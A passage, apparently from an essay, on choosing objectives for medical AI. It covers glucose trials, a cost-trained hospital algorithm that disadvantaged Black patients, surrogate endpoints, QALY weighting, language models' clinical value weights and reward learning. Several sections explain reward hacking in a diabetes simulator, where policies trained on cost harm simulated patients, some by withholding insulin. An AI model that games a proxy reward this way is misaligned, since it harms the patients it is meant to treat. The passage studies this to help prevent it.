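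ACCORD, a trial of glucose control in type 2 diabetes, more closely resembles what an AI system would do, because it tested the pursuit of a target rather than a particular drug. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (2008) reports on the trial's 10,251 patients, who were at high risk of heart disease. Doctors aimed to bring glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average glucose over about three months, below 6.0% in one group and to between 7.0% and 7.9% in the other. They could choose any combination of the available drugs.

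After a year, the typical level was 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group. But the investigators stopped the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years because 257 patients in that group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group. The intensive group had fewer nonfatal heart attacks, 186 compared with 235, so a reward that counted only those would have favoured the treatment under which more people died.

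Nobody has fully explained the deaths. Dangerously low glucose is a plausible cause, since 10.5% of the intensive group had an episode that needed medical help, against 3.5% of the standard group. However, a later analysis by the trial's investigators found the excess deaths mainly among patients whose glucose stayed high despite intensive treatment. This suggests that the effort to lower glucose, rather than low glucose itself, may have caused the harm. If so, automated treatment is a concern, because a system rewarded for reaching a target has the most reward to gain by intensifying treatment for patients who don't respond.

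### An algorithm that predicted spending

Many American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and closer follow-up. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used product at one large academic hospital. The software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs.

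Although sicker people cost more on average, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores. Among patients above the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients (4.8 versus 3.8). Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. In the simulation, the share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

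The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. A developer who checked the accuracy of its cost predictions would have found nothing wrong.

Changing the target helped a great deal. The researchers trained new models on the same hospital's data, and the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They then worked with the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in a national set of 3.7 million patients. A target that combined health with cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. (A count of diagnoses is a proxy too, since it misses illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor.)

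Obermeyer and co-workers later advised organizations, in the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), to write down what each algorithm should predict and compare it with what it does predict. In 2024 the US health department issued an anti-discrimination rule requiring hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to look for decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A search by inputs could easily miss the racial bias in this case, because the bias came from what the algorithm was built to predict.

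### Insulin on a budget

The hospital algorithm only ranked patients, but a system that also treats them can change their condition, and so can raise its score in ways that rarely occurred in the data. Researchers have studied this with an FDA-approved simulator of type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, a program receives the simulated patient's glucose readings and insulin doses from the past four hours and sets the next dose.

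Pan and colleagues introduced the task as an example of reward hacking, with health risk as the proxy and cost as the true objective. They were considering a poorer patient who would choose the cheapest treatment over the safest. Larger neural networks reduced the risk of dangerously low glucose more than smaller ones did, but they used more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment still cost more overall, so the extra insulin must have cost more than the avoided visits saved.

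*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reverses the roles of cost and health. Its proxy reward prioritizes saving money, and its true reward is a standard measure of health risk. This is probably the more worrying arrangement for a hospital. The two rewards were correlated under the starting policy, which imitated a conventional insulin controller, so the proxy looked reasonable. Training on the proxy alone then made the patient's health score more than eight times worse.

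*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which tests a way to correct such proxies, describes the same result on this task, in which costs fell but health risk did not.

### Why the correlation breaks

A correlation is an average over the situations in the data. Suppose a patient under ordinary care is always in one of three situations, with invented scores where higher is better:

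| Situation | Share of time | Money score | Health score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady glucose, usual insulin | 90% | 8 | 9 |
| Glucose too low, hospital visit | 9% | 0 | 3 |
| Hardly any insulin, glucose very high | 1% | 10 | 0 |

The correlation between money and health is 0.84, which most researchers would call strong. Almost all of it comes from the difference between steady glucose and hospital visits, which together make up 99% of the data. But withholding insulin has the highest money score, so a policy that maximizes money will always withhold insulin. This raises the average money score from 7.3 to 10 and lowers the average health score from 8.4 to 0.

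More records of ordinary care wouldn't help much. They would make the estimate of 0.84 more precise, but doctors would still almost never withhold insulin, so the records would contain few examples of the situation that matters most.

Pan and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested nine imperfect proxies across four simulated tasks, including traffic control and a video game. Optimizing the proxy lowered the true reward in five cases, and most of those proxies were positively correlated with the true reward.

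Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a definition. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as ordinary care, and reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy gives a worse true result than the base policy did. They also prove a limit on how bad the result can be:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

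J is a policy's average reward, R is the true reward, R̃ is the proxy and *r* is the correlation between them under the base policy. The new policy is π and the base policy is π₀. Each σ is a reward's standard deviation under the base policy, and dividing by it puts both rewards on the same scale. χ² measures how far the new policy moves patients away from situations that were common under the base policy. It is calculated by squaring each situation's share of time under the new policy, dividing by its share under the base policy, adding up the results and subtracting one. The formula doesn't cover policies that reach situations the base policy never did.

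For the policy that always withholds insulin, χ² is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. Its money score rises by 1.17 standard deviations, but the square-root term is 5.40, so the formula does not rule out a large loss of health. A policy that only prevents the hospital visits keeps glucose steady 99% of the time. Its money score rises by only 0.31 standard deviations, but this exceeds the square-root term of 0.17, so the formula guarantees that health improves. The average health score rises from 8.4 to 8.9.

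This suggests rewarding the system for saving money but penalizing it for leaving familiar situations. The true rewards in the insulin task are given in thousands, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Health score |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on money alone | −599.0 |
| Money, with a penalty for unusual doses | −73.4 |
| Money, with a penalty for unusual combinations of condition and dose | −47.6 |
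| Trained on health risk directly | −43.4 |

The penalty on doses compares the two policies' choices for a patient in a given condition, much like the penalties developers usually use when training language models on human preferences. It failed here because small changes add up. A policy can give slightly less insulin than usual at each of the day's 288 decisions, so that no single dose looks strange but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty that includes the patient's condition detects this drift, and it recovered about 86% of the improvement achieved by training on health risk itself.

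These results are best cases because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true reward, and a real designer could not observe the true reward. For the most successful kind of penalty, the weakest setting gave −164.0 and the strongest gave −113.3, both worse than leaving the base policy unchanged.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tried to avoid relying on the true reward in this way. They assumed that the true reward could be any function with a given correlation to the proxy, and trained the policy to do as well as possible in the worst case. On the insulin task, their method scored −48.2 on health risk, compared with −49.7 for the earlier method and −79.7 for the base policy in their runs. Training the earlier method's penalty more thoroughly gave −48.3, so the new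 objective itself made almost no difference to the simulated patient's health.

The gain was in the worst case. On a scale where the base policy always scores 0, the earlier method scored −27.54 under the least favourable reward, the more thoroughly trained version −8.79 and the new method −1.71. That is a large improvement, but the new policy would still score below the base policy under some reward consistent with the assumptions. Liu and colleagues calculated these figures for a correlation of 0.9, so a designer with a less faithful proxy would have a weaker guarantee.

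Keeping a system close to ordinary care also can't fix a proxy that is already wrong in ordinary care. The hospital algorithm disadvantaged Black patients without behaving in any new way, because cost understated their needs in the existing data.

### When a stand-in is good enough

AI systems should be rewarded for some stand-in measures as well as final outcomes, because final outcomes can take too long to appear. Diabetes can take decades to damage the kidneys, and a system trained only on that outcome would be learning from treatments that doctors had since abandoned. In the 1990s, people with HIV could not wait years for researchers to count deaths in trials. Regulators began to accept the amount of virus in the blood as evidence that a drug worked, and the drug combinations approved this way did save lives.

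A surrogate can also be valid for one outcome and misleading for another. In ACCORD's eye study, eye disease worsened over four years in 7.3% of the intensive group and 10.4% of the standard group. Lower glucose protected patients' eyes, but the strategy that lowered it raised the death rate.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict test for surrogates. A surrogate must predict the outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on it, so that once the surrogate is known, knowing which treatment a patient received does not help predict the outcome. Extra heartbeats predicted death, but they failed the second requirement because the drugs had a deadly effect that the heartbeat count did not reflect.

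Few surrogates pass such a strict test, so researchers usually check across many randomized trials whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. *Disease-Free Survival Versus Overall Survival As a Primary End Point for Adjuvant Colon Cancer Studies* (Sargent, Wieand and colleagues, 2005) reports such a check on 18 trials with 20,898 patients. Survival without a recurrence at three years was a good guide to overall survival at five, so using it can save two years of waiting.

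Even this evidence applies only to treatments like those in the trials. Statins lower LDL cholesterol and prevent deaths, so torcetrapib looked very promising when it lowered LDL by 25% and raised HDL, which was thought to be protective, by 72%. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reported a trial of 15,067 people in which 93 patients who took the drug died, compared with 59 who did not take it. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, which the cholesterol measurements could not show.

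An AI policy is a new treatment in this sense, even if it uses only old drugs, because it may combine and time them in ways no trial has tested. To validate its reward, developers would need to compare several policies in randomized trials long enough to see whether those that scored higher on the surrogate also left patients healthier. They would have to record deaths and serious side effects separately, including any the surrogate leaves out. They would also need to repeat at least part of this work after retraining, since a more strongly optimized policy may raise the surrogate score in a different way.

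## Weighing one outcome against another, and who sets the weights

Suppose developers ran such a trial, recorded every outcome correctly, and found that one AI policy left more patients alive while the other left fewer survivors on dialysis. To judge which policy is better, someone would have to decide how much a year on dialysis is worth compared with a year without it. Doctors and health economists can assign a number to this, but the number depends on the method they use and whom they ask.

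### Putting a number on a state of health

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes three common methods for valuing health outcomes. One is the *rating scale*, on which a person marks where life on dialysis falls between death and perfect health. This is quick, but the person doesn't have to consider giving anything up.

In a *time trade-off*, an interviewer asks a person how many years in good health they would accept in exchange for, say, ten years on dialysis. If the answer is seven, the utility of dialysis is 7/10, or 0.7.

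In a *standard gamble*, the person chooses between ten years on dialysis for certain and a gamble that gives ten years in good health with probability *p* and death with probability 1 − *p*. The interviewer changes *p* until the person has no preference. If good health counts as 1 and death as 0, the gamble is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so the utility of dialysis is also *p*.

Multiplying a utility by the time spent in that state gives QALYs. Ten years at 0.7 come to 7 QALYs.

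The two choice-based methods often disagree because each measures something besides health. Take a man who thinks life on dialysis is 80% as good as full health, but who values each future year 5% less than the one before. In a time trade-off over ten years, he gives up his last years, which matter least to him, so he will give up about two and a half years instead of two, for a score of 0.75. In a standard gamble, he may dread immediate death so much that he refuses any risk above 10%, for a score of 0.9. Wording also affects people's choices. In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues found that surgery for lung cancer was more attractive to people who were told the chance of surviving it than to people who were told the chance of dying.

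Patients who live with a condition often rate it higher than healthy people who imagine it, partly because they have adapted. Using patients' ratings would therefore give the people who have coped best the weakest claim to a cure, even though it sounds fairer. If the public rates dialysis at 0.6 and patients rate it at 0.8, a transplant that restores full health gains 0.4 QALY a year by the public's figures and only 0.2 by the patients'.

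### New weights for old evidence

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether the health service should fund new medicines, uses the public's ratings of health states. Patients fill in a questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, about their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood. Each has five levels, which makes 3,125 possible health states. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) used time trade-offs in 1,200 interviews to value 102 of these states and a statistical model to estimate the rest. Anxiety, depression and trouble with usual activities now count for relatively more than in the older weights from the 1990s.

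NICE confirmed in August that it would adopt the new weights, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article from the drug industry's trade body. *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (ISPOR, 2026) reports the results when researchers applied the weights to 39 of NICE's past decisions. The estimated QALY gain rose by an average of 12.5% for cancer drugs and fell by 37.5% for other treatments that improve quality of life without extending life.

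A drug that costs an extra £12,000 and gains 0.40 QALY works out at £30,000 per QALY. If the new weights cut its gain to 0.25 QALY, the same drug costs £48,000 per QALY, although its effect on patients hasn't changed. NICE reports an average rise of 59% in cost per QALY for medicines that don't affect how long people live.

NICE also notes that studies in other countries have found that utilities change substantially over time. An AI system trained to maximize QALYs would keep using the weights its designers chose, so one trained last year on the British figures would reflect preferences from the 1990s.

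### When the same facts give opposite advice

Population averages can also be wrong for an individual patient. A man with advanced cancer might have to choose between strong chemotherapy, which would give him 12 months with constant tiredness and nausea, and gentler treatment, which would give him nine months in fairly good health. The published utilities for these two states of health are 0.6 and 0.9.

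| | Strong chemotherapy | Gentler treatment | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published utilities | 12 × 0.6 = 7.2 | 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 | Gentler treatment |
| He rates life on chemotherapy at 0.8 | 12 × 0.8 = 9.6 | 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 | Strong chemotherapy |

The figures are quality-adjusted months. The advice reverses even though nobody disagrees about the medical facts. The two treatments are equal when the patient rates life on chemotherapy at 8.1/12, or 0.675. If a time trade-off put his rating at 0.65 and a standard gamble put it at 0.75, the choice of interview method would decide his treatment.

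The calculation also assumes that a month's value doesn't depend on when it falls. If his daughter is getting married in the eleventh month, he may want the 12 months however bad they are. He could express that by claiming a very high utility for nausea, but this would misdescribe what he cares about.

### The weights that language models already have

A model gives some outcomes more weight than others even if its developer never chose the weights. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) measured these weights with ValuePrism, a test of 50 dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. Each dilemma has two medically reasonable options. The choices involve conflicts among four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding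 harm) and justice (balancing individual and public interests fairly).

Twenty-five American physicians answered each case once, and 12 language models answered each case ten times. In 24 cases, neither option had the support of more than 70% of the physicians. Chandak and colleagues measured the spread of answers as entropy, scaled so that an even split scores 1. The physicians' median was 0.855, which corresponds to a split of 18 to 7. The median was zero for 11 of the 12 models, so each of them gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half the cases.

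Without the instruction to choose an option, the models still recommended one in about 99% of responses. The explanations usually mentioned values on both sides, so a patient reading one could easily think the model had found the decision difficult.

To infer the weights, the researchers recorded whether each option promotes a value (+1), violates it (−1) or does neither (0). They then subtracted the second option's score from the first's to get a difference, Δ, for each value. Their formula for the probability *p* of choosing the first option is

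$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_A\Delta_A + w_B\Delta_B + w_N\Delta_N + w_J\Delta_J$$

where each *w* is the weight on one value. For example, the first option might promote beneficence, on which the second is neutral, so Δ_B is 1. It might also violate autonomy, which the second promotes, so Δ_A is −2. With invented weights of 1.0 for beneficence and 0.8 for autonomy, the right-hand side is 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the chance of choosing the first option is about 35%. Chandak and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They started with the choices, found the weights that best reproduced them, and converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

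Autonomy had a weight of 43.7% in the physicians' pooled answers. Eight of the models were no further from the pooled weights than 95% of individual physicians were. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy a weight of only 6.1% to 12.8%.

A model can fall within the physicians' range fairly easily, because noise in the physicians' choices widens it. Each physician made only 50 choices, and for 14 of the 25 that was too few to show that any value counted more than another. The labels are also uncertain. When eight physicians relabelled the options, pairs of them agreed 59% of the time, and only six of the 12 models kept the same top value under the new labels. GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained furthest from the physicians, so that result is more trustworthy than any claim about a particular model's top value.

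Even a model with a typical doctor's weights could cause problems if everyone used it. In a case that splits the panel 18 to 7, two of its doctors picked at random have a 42% chance of disagreeing, so a patient who seeks a second opinion may well get a different answer, whereas asking the same model again will nearly always produce the same one. Chandak and colleagues call this a "deployment monoculture".

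A model that recommended the first option to a random 72% of patients and the second to the rest would match the panel perfectly, but this would be a poor remedy because each patient's advice would depend on luck. The doctors' disagreement is a sign that the decision depends on values, so the obvious next step is to ask patients about theirs.

### Telling a model what the patient wants

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested whether models change their advice when told the patient's preferences. Four models received two cases, one about a patient on chemotherapy and one about a patient with chest discomfort. Each case came with either no stated preference or one of 12 preference statements, such as that quality of life matters more than length of life. The models rated their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

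Every model reported taking the patient's values into account whenever the case included them, but the ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. For eight of the statements, Basu had specified in advance which way the rating should move. DeepSeek-R1's ratings moved in the specified direction for all eight, GPT-5.2's and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's for six each, and Gemini 3 Pro's for five.

The models also differed when the patient stated no preference. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. This 1.5-point gap is larger than the average effect of the patient's statements on any of the models. In this test, a clinic's choice of model could matter more than what its patients said they wanted.

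The experiment was very small, with 104 trials, each run once. No clinician checked the ratings. It is also unclear how far the ratings should have moved, since a doctor worried about a heart attack would probably recommend much the same tests whatever the patient thought about side effects. An unchanged rating counted as a failure to move in the right direction, although in some cases it may have been correct.

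Basu also tried six changes to GPT-5.2's instructions, on the chest case only. Two of them raised the number of expected shifts from four out of eight to five. One had the model score each treatment on several criteria, and the other had it report its own default leanings first. Asking the model to list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced its average shift. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the last is a reason not to assume that a model that says more about a patient's wishes will follow them more closely.

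### Other people with a stake

Treatment decisions often affect people besides the patient. Yu and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy who is fairly short but has no clear hormone deficiency. Two years of daily growth-hormone injections might make him slightly taller or do nothing. He may think that even two centimetres would be worth it, while his doctor worries about rare side effects. His parents, his insurer and the drug's manufacturer may each have a different view. Yu and colleagues show that instructions can make GPT-4 take the position of the doctor, the insurer or the parents. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore decide whose utility counts, possibly without the boy ever knowing.

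Taking a vote doesn't necessarily settle it. The three parties might rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boy | Treat now | Wait and retest | Never treat |
| Parents | Wait and retest | Never treat | Treat now |
| Insurer | Never treat | Treat now | Wait and retest |

The insurer might dislike waiting most because it would pay for more tests and perhaps for the treatment. Two of the three prefer treating now to waiting, two prefer waiting to never treating, and two prefer never treating to treating now. Whatever the group picks, a majority would rather have something else. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can always give a consistent group ranking while meeting a few modest fairness conditions.

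Adding up utilities avoids Arrow's problem, but only if a gain of 0.1 means as much for one person as for another. QALYs build in that assumption by setting full health at 1 for everybody.

The conflict is sharpest when two patients need the same organ. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same hypothetical choices that people had faced in earlier studies. The models' choices matched people's when one patient had the advantage on every attribute, but often differed when each patient had the advantage on some.

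In one of the studies, 289 people compared patients who differed in age, drinking and general health. They usually favoured the younger patient, but might choose an older one if the younger both drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

A small change in weights can produce this kind of difference. If youth is worth 4 points, light drinking 2 and good health 1, the younger patient always wins, because the other two advantages add up to only 3. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, age is still the most important attribute, but an older patient with both other advantages wins by 5 to 4. A designer would probably describe both sets of weights as "age first".

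When a coin flip was an option, people also chose it much more often than the models did. Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 human choices, which raised the best model's accuracy in predicting further choices from 58% to 77%. But the trained models missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which people had wanted a coin flip.

Training also made the models favour lighter drinkers more, as the participants had. That is an improvement only if drinking should affect who gets a kidney, which a survey of 132 people can't settle. The models are older, and the scenarios left out medical compatibility and legal rules, which also affect real allocation.

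### What a payer will spend

Whoever pays for care also has a stake, because money spent on one patient is not available for another. The price of a QALY determined whether the woman with a possible clot should have a scan. England sets such a price openly. NICE now uses a standard range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY for new medicines, up from £20,000 to £30,000. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* describes this as the first formal increase since NICE began in 1999. The drug whose cost went from £30,000 to £48,000 per QALY would have moved from inside the new range to well above it.

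The government chose the new figure, and NICE needed a direction from the health secretary to apply it. For very rare diseases the range is £100,000 to £300,000, so the health service may pay up to ten times as much for the same gain in health. That difference comes from a policy of encouraging companies to develop drugs for small groups of patients, and could not be derived from measurements of health.

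The Affordable Care Act and the Inflation Reduction Act already limit the use of QALYs in Medicare, the US federal programme mainly for older people, according to PIPC's *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act* (2025). PIPC is an advocacy group that wants to go further. It supports a bill, U.S. Congress' *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025), that would prohibit QALYs and similar measures in coverage and payment decisions across federal health programmes. The bill dates from June 2025, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 3864 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as in committee.

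Opponents of QALYs argue that they discriminate against disabled people. Ten more years of life count as 10 QALYs for someone in full health, but only 6 for someone whose disability has a weight of 0.6. Tony Coelho, who wrote the Americans with Disabilities Act, supported an earlier version of the House bill to ban the use of QALYs, according to the Washington Examiner's *House votes to ban use of 'quality-adjusted life years'*.

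The objection is serious for AI because a system that maximized QALYs could learn to favour patients without disabilities even if nobody gave it that aim. Designers could count every added year of life as 1 and give separate credit for improvements in quality, but a year in a coma would then count as much as a year in good health.

### One number or several

Designers disagree about whether to combine these aims in a single number or keep them separate. The best argument for a single number is that inconsistent trade-offs waste health. Suppose a hospital's AI system approves a treatment on one ward that costs £60,000 and gains one QALY, but rejects treatments on another ward that would gain one QALY for £10,000 each. Spending the £60,000 on the second ward instead would lose one QALY and gain six. A system that applied the same price per QALY on both wards would not approve the first treatment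 while rejecting the others.

Weisenthal argues that a patient's treatment problem has only one best solution, the one that maximizes the patient's own expected utility, even though a chatbot may give different answers to a doctor and an insurer. He concedes that designers may need to handle several outcomes separately when a trial measures only one of them.

The case for several objectives rests mainly on the fact that developers train a system before they know who its patients will be. If they combine survival and independence into one score during training, the system may never learn about treatments that would suit a patient with different priorities. A weighted average can even exclude a treatment completely. Consider three treatments, with invented scores out of 100:

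| | Survival | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 90 | 20 |
| Treatment B | 50 | 50 |
| Treatment C | 20 | 90 |

With equal weights, A and C score 55 and B scores 50. Any other weights raise either A or C above 55 and leave B at 50, so B never has the highest score. Yet many patients would choose B to avoid a very bad result on either measure.

Supporters of a single number can fairly reply that the scores in this example could be multiplied instead of averaged, which gives B 2,500 and the others 1,800. But a designer would have to know in advance that patients feel this way. Medical ethicists have also long declined to rank the four principles that ValuePrism uses, because they hold that the right balance depends on the patient's circumstances.

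Separate objectives therefore seem better for training and testing a general health care AI. But caring for a patient requires choosing one option, and that choice implies a rate of exchange between outcomes. When a decision mainly affects the patient, the patient should set that rate. A patient can't fairly set the rate for a shared budget or a donated kidney, so a public body has to set it and be accountable for the result.

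A system that keeps the outcomes separate could also make the patient's part easier. It could show the man with cancer that strong chemotherapy is the better choice if he thinks life on it would be more than about two-thirds as good as full health. He would only have to say whether he thought it would be above or below that level, which is much easier than giving an exact utility. With five outcomes, though, he would have four rates of exchange to settle, and few patients would want to answer that many questions.

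## Learning the objective from clinicians and written criteria

Few designers or patients can put a number on every trade-off, so researchers have tried to learn the objective from clinicians. Some infer it from the treatments clinicians chose, some from comparisons between patients who did well and those who did badly, and some from written criteria for a good answer. All of these methods depend on choices people made by hand, though the choices are harder to see than in a formula.

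### Inferring a reward from treatment decisions

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with records of what doctors did and looks for a reward that would explain their choices. A system can then use ordinary reinforcement learning to look for a policy that maximizes that reward. If the reward captures what the doctors were trying to achieve, the system might find better ways to achieve it, whereas a system that only copied their doses could at best match them.

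Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, applied the method to intensive care patients on ventilators. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back, but every extra day on the ventilator adds cost and risk. The program could keep the patient on the ventilator or take them off, and choose one of four dose levels of the sedative propofol.

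The researchers wrote most of the reward themselves, with guidance from clinicians at a Pennsylvania hospital. It had terms for stable vital signs, for removing the tube successfully and for time on the ventilator. They used the patient records only to estimate the seven weights on these terms. They assumed that a doctor treating a patient in state *s* chooses action *a* with probability

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a',R)}}$$

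Q* is again the long-run value of an action, here under reward R, and α measures how consistently doctors choose the better action. Suppose removing the tube is worth 2 and leaving it in is worth 1. Doctors then remove it 73% of the time if α is 1 and 95% of the time if α is 3. The program favours the weights that make the recorded decisions most probable.

The estimated weights suggested that doctors paid more attention to stable heart rate and breathing than to oxygen levels and ventilator settings. That may be true, but if nearly all patients already had good oxygen levels by the time doctors considered removing the tube, the records would contain little evidence of how much doctors cared about oxygen.

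More generally, many rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose a doctor gives the woman with three possible illnesses half a litre of fluid. By the invented figures used earlier, two litres would give her a 0.68 chance of reaching her blood pressure target and a 0.75 chance of survival, while half a litre would give her chances of 0.52 and 0.81 respectively. If the doctor puts a weight *w* on blood pressure and 1 − *w* on survival, half a litre is the better choice whenever *w* is below 27%. The decision fits both a doctor who cares only about survival and one who gives blood pressure a quarter of the weight.

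These two doctors could treat the next patient differently. Suppose two litres gives him 0.90 on blood pressure and 0.70 on survival, and half a litre gives 0.50 and 0.75. The doctor who cares only about survival chooses half a litre again, but the other now prefers two litres (a weighted score of 0.75 against 0.69). A system that inferred the wrong weight from the woman's treatment would make the wrong choice for this man.

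More records narrow the range of possible rewards but can't reduce it to one. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that if researchers assume only that doctors act optimally, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. The formula above rules out the zero reward, but doubling every reward and halving α gives the same predictions.

Inverse reinforcement learning also picks up habits and errors. The formula treats an occasional odd decision as noise, but a consistent habit as something doctors value. If a unit removes breathing tubes only in the morning because few staff work at night, the inferred reward may give credit for an extra night on the ventilator. Yu and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty when the first method they tried never settled on a policy. They partly blamed shortages of intensive care beds and doctors'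 personal preferences, which affected how long patients stayed and how often they had a tube put in or taken out.

### Learning from comparisons

A designer who doesn't want to assume that doctors acted well can ask people which of two results is better. The usual way to turn such comparisons into a reward is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

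$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}}$$

This is the probability that a judge prefers course of care *i* to course *j*, where R is each course's total reward. If the totals are 2 and 1, the judge prefers the first 73% of the time, as in the ventilator example, because this is the same formula applied to two options. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, so comparisons can't show whether both courses were good or both were terrible.

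Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, obtained comparisons without asking doctors to make any. When a patient leaves hospital or dies, a doctor writes a discharge summary of what happened. Tan and colleagues had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read the summaries for 25,370 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital and give each a score:

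| Score | Course of the illness |
|---|---|
| 1 | Died suddenly or early, when better treatment might have helped |
| 2 | Died after a long or largely irreversible decline |
| 3 | Survived with severe lasting harm, or close to death |
| 4 | Survived with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survived with good recovery |

In each pair of stays, the one with the higher score counts as preferred. The language model also rated, from 0 to 1, how much information each summary gave about sepsis treatment. A pair's weight in training is the gap between its scores multiplied by both ratings. With ratings of 0.9 and 0.8, a pair scored 5 and 2 has a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16, while a pair scored 5 and 4 has a weight of 0.72. A neural network learned from these pairs to assign a reward to each four-hour step, based on the patient's condition and the doses of fluid and vasopressor.

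Tan and colleagues then trained treatment policies on this reward and on three hand-written ones. One counted only survival, one added organ failure and lactate, and one added NEWS2, an early-warning score based on vital signs. To compare the policies, they measured how far each patient's actual doses were from a policy's recommendations and whether patients with larger differences did worse, after adjusting for age, severity and other illnesses. The table shows the change in outcomes associated with doses one standard deviation further from each policy's recommendations.

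| Policy trained on | Odds of death | Days alive without organ support, first week | Hours until shock resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | × 1.62 | −0.84 | +7.8 |
| Survival only | × 1.65 | −0.62 | +5.1 |
| Survival, organ failure and lactate | × 1.65 | −0.64 | +5.4 |
| Survival and NEWS2 | × 1.36 | −0.49 | +6.5 |
| Nothing (random doses) | × 0.99 | +0.21 | −4.2 |

The policy trained on summaries did about as well as the survival-based policies on deaths and had the strongest link to recovery. Results were similar in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

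The results for the random policy are a reason for caution. Patients whose doses differed more from the random ones recovered from shock about four hours sooner, although nobody could benefit from ignoring a random policy. Random doses are middling on average, so the patients furthest from them probably include many who needed almost no treatment. Distance from a policy therefore partly reflects how sick a patient was, even after the adjustments. The reward learned from summaries favours light treatment for less severely ill patients, so its good results could partly have the same explanation. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their results are associations and do not show that following the policy would help.

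Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries. The language model agreed with an individual clinician 72% of the time, and two clinicians agreed with each other 74% of the time. This is good evidence that the model applies the scale as doctors would, but it doesn't show that the scale is right. The researchers wrote the scale, and it contains value judgements that few patients would share. The difference between a sudden death and a slow, expected one carries the same weight as the difference between a slow death and survival with severe harm. Under the instructions, a move to hospice care also strongly favours a score of 3, even if the patient wanted it.

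The summaries also don't solve the credit assignment problem. A summary covers the whole hospital stay, but the treatment data cover at most 72 hours around the start of sepsis. If another infection in the second week lowers a patient's score, training will attribute the lower score to the doses given in the first few days.

### HealthBench

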